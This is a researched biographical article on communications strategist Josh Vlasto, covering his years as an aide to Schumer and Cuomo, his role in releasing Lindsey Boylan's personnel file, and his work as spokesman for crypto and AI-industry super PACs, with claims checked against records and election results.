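# Josh Vlasto: from Schumer and Cuomo aide to pro-AI super PAC strategist

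## Press aide to Schumer and chief of staff to Cuomo, 2004 to 2014

Josh Vlasto is an American communications strategist and a Democrat. Since August 2025 he and the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt have led Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with $100 million from the AI industry and aims to defeat candidates who favor stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its main tool is the independent expenditure, which is uncoordinated spending, usually on advertising, that urges a vote for or against a candidate. A donor who may give a candidate only a few thousand dollars can therefore spend millions supporting the same candidate through a super PAC. The strategists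 who choose the targets and the message can matter a good deal in a close race. *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the progressive nonprofit Demand Progress had set up a project specifically to follow Leading the Future. Vlasto learned the trade working for two powerful New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo.

Vlasto's own account of those years comes mostly from one interview, The Fieldston News' *What is Albany?*, in the student newspaper of the New York school he attended. The interview is undated, but he refers to Kathy Hochul as governor, so he gave it after August 2021. His titles and dates come from a short career summary that the governor's office issued in October 2015, when Cuomo named him to Cornell University's board of trustees. The blog Public Personnel Law reprinted it in *Governor Cuomo announces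 new administrative appointments* (2015). The two accounts agree on nearly all the posts, but Vlasto told the stories in the interview ten years or more after the events, and some of the details are wrong.

### Six years with Schumer

At 12, Vlasto answered phones and made copies for Bill Clinton's presidential campaign. After graduating from Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations in 2004, he went straight to Washington for an entry-level job in Schumer's office, where one of his main duties was to drive the senator when the regular driver couldn't. He moved up to legislative aide for transportation and homeland security, then decided he belonged in the press office. The governor's office left out the entry-level job and listed him as a legislative aide first, then as press secretary from 2007 to 2010.

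Vlasto remembered Schumer's press office as a "total crash course in political communications in the biggest media market". Schumer wanted New Yorkers to see him at the front of every issue, so the staff made announcements constantly and dealt with reporters and crises as they came. Vlasto called Schumer the smartest political practitioner in the country. He was most impressed that the senator worked on the big issues and still paid attention to small ones where he could make a difference.

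His example began on March 14, 2007, when a gunman in Greenwich Village killed two auxiliary police officers, Eugene Marshalik, 19, and Nicholas Pekearo, 28. The city had about 4,500 auxiliaries, who work part-time and wear uniforms but carry no weapons. The federal government pays a death benefit, then about $300,000, to the families of public safety officers killed in the line of duty. QNS (2008) reported that the Justice Department denied the benefit to both families that September. According to VINnews (2008), the department reasoned that the city's auxiliaries did not qualify because they had no authority to make arrests.

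In Vlasto's telling, he read about the problem in the *Daily News* and sent the article to Schumer. They held a press conference with Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly and the officers' parents. The acting attorney general told them on a conference call that the law was the law. President George W. Bush then nominated Alberto Gonzales as attorney general, and Schumer, who sat on the committee that considers such nominees, told Vlasto he would vote no unless Gonzales promised to approve the benefits on his first day. Gonzales agreed and did so.

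The nominee can't have been Gonzales, who had been attorney general since 2005. The story fits Michael Mukasey, whom Bush chose in mid-September 2007 to succeed Gonzales, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mukasey confirmed as attorney general*. When Bush announced the choice, he named an acting attorney general to serve until the Senate voted (Bush, 2007, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The student reporter, rather than Vlasto, may have confused the names. With the name corrected, the first half of the story is consistent, because the refusal, the acting attorney general and the nomination all date from the same autumn.

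The end of the story still doesn't fit the record. The Senate confirmed Mukasey on November 8, 2007, the date of Bush's *Statement on Senate Confirmation of Michael B. Mukasey as Attorney General*. The Justice Department announced the benefits five and a half months later, on April 24, 2008. In March, Schumer was still asking for them. He and Kelly publicly criticized the refusal, and Schumer phoned Mukasey after an appeal hearing, as WABC-TV reported in *Schumer appeals to AG for aux. cop benefits*. He told the station he was confident that Mukasey would agree once he looked at the case. Schumer would have had little reason to say that if he already had a promise.

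Mukasey may have offered some vaguer assurance in the autumn. But the department gave other reasons for changing its mind, citing Kelly's testimony at the hearing and new evidence that the gunman had shot the two men because he took them for regular police. Mayor Michael Bloomberg had also written to Mukasey and called him, according to WABC-TV. Schumer did take up the case and press the attorney general in person, but the only source for the bargain over a confirmation vote is Vlasto's memory, and his account fits the dates badly.

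### The 2010 campaign and the governor's office

After six years Vlasto wanted something new, and in 2010 he joined the campaign for governor of Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. He said he was the campaign's press secretary. Newsday, in a rundown of Cuomo's advisers, listed him as one of three press officers from other Democratic offices, without giving their titles. The governor's office left the campaign out of its summary. No source contradicts the title Vlasto gave, but no independent source confirms it. The campaign took an RV to all 62 counties, and Vlasto recalled Cuomo's instruction to beat the Republican, Carl Paladino, on everything from policy to fundraising.

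After Cuomo won, he made Vlasto deputy communications director in the Executive Chamber, the governor's own office and staff. Vlasto worked under the communications director, Richard Bamberger, whom WNYC's *Cuomo's People* (2011) listed among the new governor's senior staff. Vlasto called the change from Schumer's office "night and day". He knew the state's politics well but had little idea how power worked in Albany, the capital. He told the student reporter that a New York governor is very strong compared with those of other states, because the governor can advance an agenda through the budget and is the chief dispenser of patronage.

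Same-sex marriage was the administration's first big test of that power. The State Senate had rejected it 38 to 24 in 2009, and Republicans had since won the majority. By mid-June 2011 supporters had 29 of the 30 Democrats and needed three Republicans, as Newsday recounted. They also needed Dean Skelos, the Republican majority leader, who controlled what reached the floor, to allow a vote on a bill he opposed.

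Vlasto attributed the result to a deal. Cuomo asked Skelos to allow a vote, whether or not the bill would pass, and in return the governor would keep Democrats from attacking Republicans who voted no. Steven Cohen, who ran the marriage effort for Cuomo, described much the same deal in City & State's oral history *How New York almost didn't legalize same-sex marriage* (2019). He added that only three senators were supposed to speak: Tom Duane, who would introduce the bill; the Republican Stephen Saland; and Rubén Díaz, the one Democrat against it.

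Vlasto and Cohen disagree about what nearly went wrong on the night of June 24. In Vlasto's version, a Democratic senator began criticizing the Republicans, and Skelos called Cuomo to say he was pulling the bill. Cuomo told him to wait, then phoned the lieutenant governor, Robert Duffy, who was presiding, and told him not to let Skelos close the vote. The senator stopped and the bill passed. In Cohen's version, a long list of Democrats wanted to speak after all. Cohen phoned Cuomo, who told him to fix it. Cohen and the governor's counsel then pulled the Democratic leader, John Sampson, off the floor, and Cohen threatened to spend the rest of his own career trying to end Sampson's.

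The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2011), partly supports both Vlasto's and Cohen's accounts. Díaz attacks the Republicans, calling their party "a tool of the Democratic Governor", while Duffy repeatedly tries to hold him to two minutes. But everyone had expected Díaz to speak and, according to Cohen, to rant, so it would be odd if his speech alone had made Skelos panic. Duffy also mentions a long list of senators waiting to explain their votes. After the next speech, Duane's, Duffy announces that the two sides have agreed to only two more. Somebody had cut the list in the meantime, which is what Cohen claimed to have done. A call from Skelos to Cuomo would not appear in a transcript, but Duffy did stop the proceedings near the end to confer with Skelos and a Democratic senator. Both calls may have happened, although each man's story is flattering, Vlasto's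 to his boss and Cohen's to himself.

The bill passed 33 to 29. Vlasto described Cuomo winning over three Republicans one by one, but four voted yes. By Cohen's account, there was a fourth because Cuomo had promised two hesitant senators, Saland and Mark Grisanti, that neither would have to cast the deciding 32nd vote. If the student paper paraphrased him correctly, Vlasto was also wrong that no other state had legalized same-sex marriage through its political process. The legislatures of Vermont and New Hampshire had passed same-sex marriage laws in 2009, and Saland cited New Hampshire's statute on the Senate floor that night.

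Vlasto was modest about his own part. He recalled that, as crowds gathered in Manhattan and broadcasters carried the governor's press conference abroad, he told Cuomo they might not have understood how big a deal this was.

Vlasto's other long story is about Route 73, the main road into the Adirondack mountains, which a storm had washed out. The transportation commissioner told Cuomo that repairs would take a month. Cuomo called the contractor and demanded that the road open the following week. He offered any help the contractor needed, but said it would get no more state contracts if the road didn't open in time. Three days later, Vlasto said, he and the governor went upstate and the road was open.

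This is almost certainly the damage from Tropical Storm Irene, which wrecked the highway on August 28, 2011, as Tuhus described in *When Irene Reached the Adirondacks*. Vlasto placed it near spring, at the start of the tourist season, but local people feared losing the end of the season, according to the Adirondack Explorer. The road did reopen quickly. The transportation department had first called the closure indefinite, the Adirondack Explorer reported, but both lanes opened on September 12, fifteen days after the flood. Cuomo had publicly promised one lane by September 15 and both by September 25. The repair took about 2,700 hours of work and 150,000 tons of stone. Vlasto's three days could be the last part of the work, after the phone call, but he is the only source for the call.

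Vlasto acknowledged that some people might call the governor's threat mean. He has elsewhere criticized Cuomo's office as a place to work, but he defended the threat because a whole local economy depended on the road. Assemblyman Daniel O'Donnell told City & State that the governor's staff threatened him too, when he introduced his own marriage bill in 2011. He said they cursed at him and told him he would never work again, but he did not name them.

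### Chief of staff

Both of these stories date from 2011, when Vlasto was deputy communications director. Much less information is available about his later, more senior job as chief of staff. Press accounts say he held it from 2013 to 2014, but the governor's office confirmed only the title and the order of the two posts, not their dates. The press dates fit the known limits. Benjamin Lawsky, another former Schumer aide, was chief of staff when Cuomo took office in January 2011, and Vlasto had left for the private sector by October 2015.

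The title also suggests a higher rank than it carried. The White House chief of staff is the president's top aide, but in Albany the top aide is the secretary to the governor, which WNYC called the top job in the administration when Cohen took it. The secretary still ranked higher in 2017, when *Cuomo Promotes Chief of Staff, Melissa DeRosa, to Be His Secretary* (Foderaro, 2017) described DeRosa's move as a promotion. Larry Schwartz replaced Cohen as secretary in 2011, Newsday reported, and stayed until January 2015, when *Staffing changes announced by New York State's Governor Andrew M. Cuomo* (Public Personnel Law, 2015) listed a successor. If the press dates are right, Vlasto ranked below Schwartz throughout.

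It was still a job close to the governor. City & State (2023), writing about Hochul's administration, described a chief of staff who runs the governor's office, staff and schedule from day to day, handles crises, and explains the governor's agenda to other elected officials. Cuomo may have divided the work differently. Vlasto said that when he worked for Cuomo, events usually wrecked the weekly schedule early on, though he did not tie the remark to either post.

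Vlasto also told a story, undated and with no other source, about a water pipe that broke at a Chobani yogurt plant on the line between two towns. The towns were fighting over who should fix it, and the company's chief executive warned Cuomo that he might have to move the plant. Cuomo told Vlasto, "Let's have some fun," and had the state police track down both mayors and get them on the phone. The mayors then got the pipe fixed. Vlasto said Cuomo taught him to get into a problem and solve it instead of letting it sit for months, and that he took a relentless work ethic from Schumer.

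The student reporter also asked how he worked with people who didn't share his views. Vlasto said he had always found that part of the job fun, and that he didn't mind disagreement as long as the other person was civic-minded and rational. He argued that people who shut out the other side completely don't care about outcomes, and said he saw more of them than before in both parties.

Vlasto distinguished being political from being partisan, and said that neither Schumer nor Cuomo had ever had trouble working with the other side. He didn't define the terms, but the marriage vote suggests what he meant. Cuomo won it by bargaining with a Republican leader and keeping his own party quiet, and Vlasto approvingly described the deal as power politics. When the reporter asked about the top issues facing New Yorkers, Vlasto again brought up partisanship. He said the state was safely Democratic, but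 that "dysfunctional partisanship" was rising there and could bring back the "bad old days" when Albany got nothing done.

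## Corporate work, consulting and the Cuomo crisis, 2014 to 2022

Vlasto went from the governor's office to MacAndrews & Forbes, Ronald Perelman's investment company. Its best-known business was the cosmetics maker Revlon, which Perelman acquired in 1985, according to MacAndrews & Forbes' *Executive Leadership* page. Vlasto was a vice president at MacAndrews & Forbes by October 2015 and rose to head of corporate communications. If he left government in 2014, as press accounts say, he may have spent up to six years with the company.

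Vlasto stayed in Cuomo's circle. The announcement of his Cornell appointment, published in Public Personnel Law, also put forward two other former Cuomo aides who had moved to the private sector. Benjamin Lawsky, who ran a consulting firm, was to direct the trust for Governors Island, and Matthew Wing, who handled regional communications for Uber, was to be a director of the corporation behind Brooklyn Bridge Park. The City, a New York news site, described an informal system known as "Hotel California", in which former staff kept advising the governor on all sorts of matters. When someone texted Dani Lever, a former communications director, that "Nobody ever really leaves", she agreed.

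In September 2020 Vlasto became a managing director at Kivvit, as O'Dwyer's *Ex-NY Governor Paterson Joins Kivvit* (2020) reported. Kivvit was a public affairs firm that helped companies and other clients with government, the press and public opinion. It announced his hiring together with that of David Paterson, Cuomo's predecessor as governor, and said it had more than 90 professionals in six offices.

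Some of them were old friends from Cuomo's campaigns and office. Maggie Moran, one of the two managing partners, had been a senior adviser to Cuomo's 2010 campaign and managed his 2018 campaign. Rich Bamberger, Vlasto's former boss, had left the governor's office after nearly two years as communications director, O'Dwyer's reported. He joined Moran's firm, M Public Affairs, a month later, according to McCauley. The firm then merged with ASGK Public Strategies, which Eric Sedler had opened with Barack Obama's adviser David Axelrod. The combined company took the name Kivvit, according to Florida Politics' *M Public Affairs, AGSK Public Strategies announce merger, re-branding as Kivvit*.

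Kivvit had also received $26 million from state contracts and regularly lobbied the governor's office and legislators, according to *Ethics groups want investigation of free help Cuomo received* (2022), an Associated Press story published by Buffalo Toronto Public Media. Within three months of joining Kivvit, Vlasto began giving Cuomo free advice about a sexual harassment accusation, which made the firm's ties to the state awkward.

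### The Boylan files, December 2020

The accuser was Lindsey Boylan, who had worked for the state from 2015 to 2018, first at its economic development agency and then for the governor. City & State's *How the Cuomo administration sought to undermine Lindsey Boylan* gives a day-by-day account of the response, based on the report by Joon Kim and Anne Clark, the independent investigators Attorney General Letitia James hired.

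On December 5, 2020, Boylan described the administration on Twitter as a "toxic team environment". On December 9 she called Cuomo "one of the biggest abusers of all time". Melissa DeRosa, the secretary to the governor, texted two colleagues the same day, asking to see Boylan's "full file". On December 11 Boylan called Cuomo a sexual harasser. That day Alphonso David, formerly Cuomo's chief counsel, sent the governor's spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, his copies of records from an inquiry into complaints about Boylan. Some were marked "confidential" and "privileged".

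DeRosa testified that Vlasto was the first to propose releasing the files, in response to the tweets Boylan sent before December 13. City & State gives no other source for that claim. DeRosa had an interest in spreading the responsibility, because the investigators concluded that she made the final decision. But her request for the file on December 9 doesn't contradict her testimony, since she could have wanted to read it without wanting reporters to have it. Before the release, there was some argument over whether it was legal and whether it would help or hurt Cuomo in the press. DeRosa asked for opinions from Vlasto, Azzopardi and two senior officials, Judith Mogul and Linda Lacewell.

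On the morning of Sunday, December 13, Boylan tweeted that Cuomo had "sexually harassed me for years". DeRosa told investigators that she decided to release the file because Boylan's claims were "more and more escalating", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Cuomo report spotlights role of top aide Melissa DeRosa* (2021). Azzopardi sent the file to several former staff members, including Vlasto and Bamberger, and within hours of the tweet he was sending it to reporters. The Associated Press, *The New York Times*, the *New York Post* and the Albany *Times Union* got it that day, although an editor at the *Times Union* had told the governor's office that the paper didn't want it.

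Cuomo denied the accusation at a press conference on Monday, and Azzopardi sent the records to The Hill, CBS and NY1. On Tuesday, December 15, Vlasto sent them to the *Daily News*. The investigators said either Azzopardi or DeRosa directed him to do so. Seven other news organizations already had the records, so Vlasto did not start the leak or carry out most of it. But he gave a newspaper a former state employee's personnel records when he had no government job and was a managing director at a firm that lobbied the state. The NZ Herald reported that the investigators were especially alarmed that the governor's office sometimes trusted former aides with privileged information, though it did not tie that concern to Vlasto by name.

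DeRosa testified that Cuomo learned about the release only afterward, but Vlasto said he had assumed that the governor approved the plan. Other staff members assumed the same, because Cuomo was known as a hands-on manager, especially with the press. Their assumption isn't evidence that Cuomo gave the order, but Vlasto had worked for him for about four years and knew how he ran his office.

Meanwhile, Cuomo and his advisers were working on a letter attacking Boylan, for former colleagues to sign. DeRosa and another aide, Stephanie Benton, testified that Cuomo wrote the first draft himself. Several versions cited the complaints in Boylan's personnel file, described alleged interactions between her and male colleagues, and called her claims politically motivated. DeRosa sent a draft to eight people, including Vlasto. Most of the people she consulted told her the letter was a bad idea. Annabel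 Walsh, the governor's scheduling director, sent her a list of reasons against it that began "Don't do this", and Lever said it would be "victim shaming". The coverage does not report what Vlasto advised.

By December 17 Cuomo's team had given up on the attack and was trying to find 50 women to sign a positive statement about him. The team never published the letter, but reporters at the *New York Post* saw it, and DeRosa testified that someone passed parts of it to the *Daily News*.

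### Vlasto refuses to run the response

Boylan published a longer account in February 2021, writing that Cuomo had kissed her on the lips without her consent. Cuomo denied it under oath. More women then accused him, and Vlasto kept helping for a while. Asked who handled press inquiries, DeRosa listed a changing group and added, "Probably Josh Vlasto", according to City & State's *Ex-Cuomo aide Melissa DeRosa details efforts to combat Cuomo's unraveling* (2021).

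Vlasto did turn down some requests. When *The Washington Post* asked for comment on one story, somebody apparently suggested that he vouch for the governor. Vlasto testified that he "politely declined" and that he didn't think the best answer was "his old chief of staff saying he was 'fatherly and he touched me'". City & State's *Letitia James drops 'final' edition of Cuomo tapes* describes the transcripts containing this testimony, which James released in January 2022. It dates these discussions to early 2020, but the correct year is almost certainly 2021, since Boylan first accused Cuomo of harassment in December 2020.

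Vlasto told investigators that Cuomo asked him in early 2021 to lead the "politics and press operation" for all of the governor's overlapping crises. He said no, in part because he disagreed with the negative "style" that Cuomo and his advisers had adopted, the NZ Herald reported. Moran testified that in the same period Cuomo tried to hire Kivvit for $100,000 a month and "wanted Josh full-time". She refused and told him that they would volunteer instead, but admitted to investigators, "I didn't mean it." Vlasto said that he also declined an offer of pay.

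Vlasto's objection to the negative style is hard to reconcile with what he had done in December. He had helped release the personnel file, which was about as negative as the response got, and according to DeRosa's testimony the release was his idea. He may have changed his mind as more women came forward and Cuomo grew more defiant. Several other advisers left at about that time. But two people familiar with the matter told the NZ Herald that some of the advisers left because they had realized the attorney general's investigators would interview them. Neither person was quoted as saying this about Vlasto specifically.

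Moran also testified that it was hard to refuse Cuomo anything. People who had worked for him felt an obligation, she said, and worried about what he would do if he survived the scandal and remembered who hadn't helped. Her account fits Vlasto's own story about the road contractor, and may explain why experienced consultants gave unpaid help to a politician whose money their firm had refused.

### The finding of retaliation

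James released the investigators' report on August 3, 2021. It concluded that Cuomo had sexually harassed 11 women and that the Executive Chamber had unlawfully retaliated against Boylan. The investigators found that sending her personnel records to reporters broke laws that protect people who complain of harassment. They also found that the retaliation had frightened other women. An executive assistant who said that Cuomo had groped her told them that watching his staff try to discredit Boylan had dissuaded her from reporting him.

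Paul Fishman, an outside lawyer for the Executive Chamber, called the retaliation finding one of the report's "many errors". In a 13-page document the month before, the Chamber's lawyers had argued that the officials who discussed releasing the file wanted to correct false or misleading statements by Boylan about how and why she left her job. They also argued that neither the release nor the unsent letter had done her any "actual injury or harm". Newsday reported that Beth Garvey, the governor's counsel, had defended the release in March by telling *The New York Times* that a government office may share redacted employment records to correct inaccurate statements.

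The lawyers said that no version of the letter had circulated publicly, which is true only in a narrow sense, because reporters at two newspapers had seen it or heard parts of it. The argument about correcting the record is stronger, because Boylan's departure was one of the things in dispute. But the complaints in her file had no bearing on whether the governor had harassed her, as she alleged. James's office said it stood by the report.

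The finding concerned the conduct of the governor's office. The NZ Herald wrote more broadly that a "cadre" of Cuomo's top aides and associates had engaged in unlawful retaliation, but did not report a separate finding against Vlasto. Boylan planned to sue Cuomo and his advisers, her lawyer said. No lawsuit against Vlasto personally appears in the coverage of the case from August 2021 to February 2022.

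He lost his job within two weeks. He and Bamberger left Kivvit on Monday, August 16, saying they had "agreed to amicably part ways", according to *18 August 2021* (2021), a post on a blog hostile to Cuomo that appears to draw on a *Times Union* report. Newsday also described the parting as mutual, but included both men in an article about Cuomo allies who had lost private-sector jobs over the advice they gave him. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBT advocacy group, fired David as its president. Lacewell resigned as head of the state's Department of Financial Services. Cuomo resigned that August.

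In February 2022 the Associated Press reported that good-government groups wanted the state ethics commission to investigate whether Cuomo had broken New York's gift rules by accepting the free advice. The state bars public officials from accepting gifts or services worth more than $15 from lobbyists and from companies that do business with the state. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group said the consultants were giving away professional advice they would normally charge for. Cuomo's lawyer, Jim McGuire, replied that every politician consults a "kitchen cabinet", and that "It's called having friends." The law exempts gifts from friends and family.

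Kivvit's spokesman, Tom Meara, said that the firm had declined the work and that the former employees were "not acting on behalf of the firm". Moran's testimony that she turned down Cuomo's money supports his account. But ethics experts told the Associated Press that acting independently, on personal time, made no difference under the gift ban. David Grandeau, formerly the state's top ethics regulator, said that a lobbyist who gives professional services to an official for free commits a misdemeanor. Grandeau was describing the law in general, and the Associated Press did not say in its story whether Vlasto was personally registered as a lobbyist. Vlasto, Bamberger and the commission declined to comment. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany predicted that the commission would probably do nothing.

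### Bamberger & Vlasto

After leaving Kivvit, the two men founded Bamberger & Vlasto together. They started the firm between August 2021 and December 2, 2024, when Bamberger & Vlasto (2024) announced that it had hired James Martin as managing director. In the announcement, the firm called itself "a leading global public affairs and strategic communications firm", much the same line of work as Kivvit's, and said that the partners were building up a "communications and political advocacy practice".

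It names no clients. Martin had earlier advised Fortune 500 companies, venture capital firms and financial technology firms on crises, lawsuits and regulation, which suggests the partners wanted similar clients. His political work was all for Democrats, including Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in Arizona, which he had just left, and Kathy Hochul, who had succeeded Cuomo as governor. Vlasto had meanwhile become a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which backed candidates of both parties.

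## Fairshake and the crypto industry's election spending, 2023 to 2026

Fairshake registered as a super PAC on March 23, 2023, according to ProPublica's *Fairshake STATEMENT OF ORGANIZATION Filings*. The cryptocurrency industry had recently lost its biggest political donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had collapsed. When Fairshake made its first big attack, Bankman-Fried was awaiting sentencing for fraud and conspiracy, according to The New York Times' *Crypto PAC Jumps Into Senate Race, Opposing Katie Porter in California* (2024). The new donors included the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In December 2023, they and others announced commitments of $78 million, Fortune (2023) reported.

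It is not clear when Vlasto joined Fairshake. Fortune (2024) identified him as its spokesman on February 2, 2024, so he started within about ten months of its registration, possibly at the beginning. Boorghani's *Fairshake*, a reposted news article, calls him the "primary spokesman".

His pay is also uncertain. Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024), which covers that September, lists $2,500 to a New York company called BV Strategies for "media relations consulting". The initials match those of Bamberger & Vlasto, the firm he runs with his old boss, but the report doesn't connect the two. If BV Strategies was his, he was one of the lower-paid advisers. Fairshake paid Dockside Strategies $25,000 that month for strategic consulting, and more for producing ads. Fairshake's affiliates or donors may have paid Vlasto separately. He defended Fairshake's choices of candidates in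 public, but neither the filings nor the press coverage indicates that he made them.

Vlasto was a spokesman for both Fairshake and the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors or leaders. Cedar has run ads against senators skeptical of crypto, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by Molly White, who tracks and criticizes the industry's political spending. Cedar denies any formal connection to Fairshake.

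### The method

Fairshake's money comes from very few donors. Coinbase gave $93.5 million and Ripple $45 million between November 2023 and December 2024, according to LittleSis' *Fairshake*, a donor list compiled from election filings. In the first nine months of 2024, Fairshake received $92.4 million in contributions, of which $3,661 came from donors who gave too little for Fairshake to have to name them.

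Fairshake passes much of the money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. In September 2024 it sent $15 million to Defend American Jobs and $5 million to Protect Progress. Over the first nine months of that year, Fairshake transferred $83.8 million and spent $30.4 million on its own independent expenditures. This presumably makes it easier for a Republican to welcome help from a network that also helps Democrats.

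By November 2023, Fairshake had supported 13 House members from both parties, all on the two committees that had advanced the crypto industry's preferred bill, according to Politico's *How a crypto super PAC is trying to swing 2024* (2023). Fairshake spent $126,626 on media for Representative Patrick McHenry in September 2023, more than a year before the election, and McHenry then announced that he wouldn't run again.

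The large attacks came later and depended more on volume than on starting early. One crypto advocate quoted in Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* said Fairshake was trying to stretch its dollars "by overwhelming a few of these races".

The ads typically don't mention crypto, as Citation Needed noted. Few voters choose a senator based on crypto regulation, so an ad about a candidate's honesty or record probably does more damage than one about crypto. Leaving crypto out also keeps most viewers from learning what the sponsor wants.

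### Katie Porter, 2024

Porter, a progressive Democratic congresswoman, ran for an open Senate seat in California. She was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of crypto's best-known critics in Congress. All the candidates appeared on one primary ballot on March 5, and the top two advanced to the November election. Fairshake began reserving television and digital advertising on February 12.

Fairshake had spent over $6 million by February 28, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and spent about $10 million in total. One video attacked Porter's fundraising. CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024) reported that Fairshake said she had "taken campaign cash from the big banks, big pharma, and big oil". Her campaign replied that billionaires and corporate interests were trying to rig the primary with misinformation. Fairshake did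 bring up crypto in online ads aimed at cryptocurrency owners in the last week. These owners tend to be young, and Porter needed young voters.

Porter finished a distant third, behind the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress", according to The Columbian, while Porter blamed spending by billionaires. Both had reasons to exaggerate the ads' effect, because Fairshake wanted other politicians to fear it and Porter had to explain her defeat.

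The ads surely hurt Porter, but $10 million over three weeks is unlikely to explain all of so large a gap. Schiff's campaign was also advertising heavily and presenting Garvey as his main opponent, which helped unite Republicans behind Garvey and left Porter competing for the remaining votes.

In 2026, crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million against another Democrat, Juliana Stratton, in the Illinois Senate primary (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Stratton won the primary and then the seat. The two states and their candidates differ in many ways, but $10 million was clearly not enough by itself to end a Senate campaign.

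### Sherrod Brown, 2024 and 2026

Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, mattered more to the industry than Porter because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, where crypto bills had stalled. Fairshake's network first committed $12 million to help his Republican opponent, the blockchain businessman Bernie Moreno, and had raised that to $40 million by late September 2024, according to a CoinDesk report carried by Cryptonewz (2024). The Land, an Ohio news site, put the spending at more than four times what crypto interests spent on any other Senate race that year.

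Brown lost to Bernie Moreno by less than 4 points, on the same day that Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11. Brown did much better than his party, and the state's Republican lean may have been a simpler reason for his defeat than crypto spending, since almost any Democrat would have been in trouble there. Still, the margin was small enough that $40 million in advertising could have decided it. Fairshake claimed credit, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who took over the Banking Committee, also credited the industry when he thanked donors at a crypto conference in August 2025, saying "Literally, the industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate".

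In 2026 Brown ran again, in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Brown won decisively on a night when Democrats did very well.

The industry spent 50 percent more against Brown than it had when he lost in the same state, but this time he won. He faced a different opponent, and he might have won by more without the ads. But the swing from a strong Republican year to a strong Democratic one evidently mattered more than the money, and Fairshake had been claiming credit for that swing since 2024.

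### Whether the money frightens legislators

The main criticism of Fairshake is that fear of its spending influences legislators, even if it decides few elections. The Intercept (2024) quoted a critic who said that the key to the industry's plan was "taking out anybody who opposes them". A legislator who saw the $40 million spent in Ohio may decide that opposing the industry in a vote on digital assets isn't worth the risk. White argued that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress comes from this fear.

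Vlasto presented Fairshake's election spending as coalition building. When James Walkinshaw, a candidate Fairshake backed, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Virginia in June 2025, Vlasto welcomed him to "the growing, bipartisan coalition in Congress". He argued that the race had shown again that attacking candidates for accepting the crypto industry's support doesn't move voters, according to Cryptonewz (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk report.

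Crypto firms also say they choose candidates openly, using grades from the advocacy group Stand With Crypto. A legislator can therefore find out what the industry wants. But the grades are hardly independent, because Coinbase, Fairshake's largest donor, launched Stand With Crypto (Fortune, 2024).

Vlasto's answer covers whether voters mind the money, but not how it affects the people they elect. Brown's case is the best evidence on the second question. He had once said digital assets helped criminals and harmed consumers, but during the 2026 campaign he gave muted answers about them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* (2026). He may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to spend a campaign on a minor issue, but losing his seat after $40 million of crypto advertising probably contributed.

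Fear of Fairshake's spending has not always won the crypto industry the votes it wanted. After the 2024 elections, Congress passed a law promoting stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. But *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats blocked the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, in September 2026. They did so weeks before an election, even though the size of Fairshake's funds was well known in Washington.

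### The 2026 elections

Fairshake began 2026 with $191 million and took in $380 in contributions and $2.7 million in bank interest by the end of May, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that Republicans, who had by then delivered much of what the industry wanted, were angry that Fairshake hadn't announced whom it would help.

The Fairshake network spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, Grigera Naón reported. It spent another $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in Democratic primaries. Fairshake backed 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats for the House in November, a list that fits Vlasto's word "bipartisan" better than the network's spending does.

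Afterward a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the super PAC had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White's count was almost the same, but she separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

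Many of the easy wins cost little. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that crypto groups had spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. Such spending can still be useful, because a safe incumbent may be grateful and will be voting on crypto bills for years. But it makes the win rate, including the 91% Fairshake claimed for 2024, nearly useless as a measure of whether the ads change results.

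The crypto industry did win some races. Fairshake spent about $13.5 million in Nebraska against Dan Osborn, an independent whose challenge to the Republican senator Pete Ricketts was unexpectedly strong, and Ricketts kept his seat. Crypto groups also spent nearly $8 million helping Andy Barr win the Republican Senate primary in Kentucky, and he went on to win the seat. White found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the industry spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. The industry did better in those races than in the competitive general elections, where Fairshake lost three of four. Advertising can have more influence in primaries because voters can't simply follow their party.

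Vlasto's claim about voters held up less well. A comfortable win for Fairshake's candidate in one Virginia race was weak evidence for a general rule, and by November 2026 there were clear exceptions. Lang and Price reported that some progressive Democrats won primaries that year by attacking their opponents' ties to crypto.

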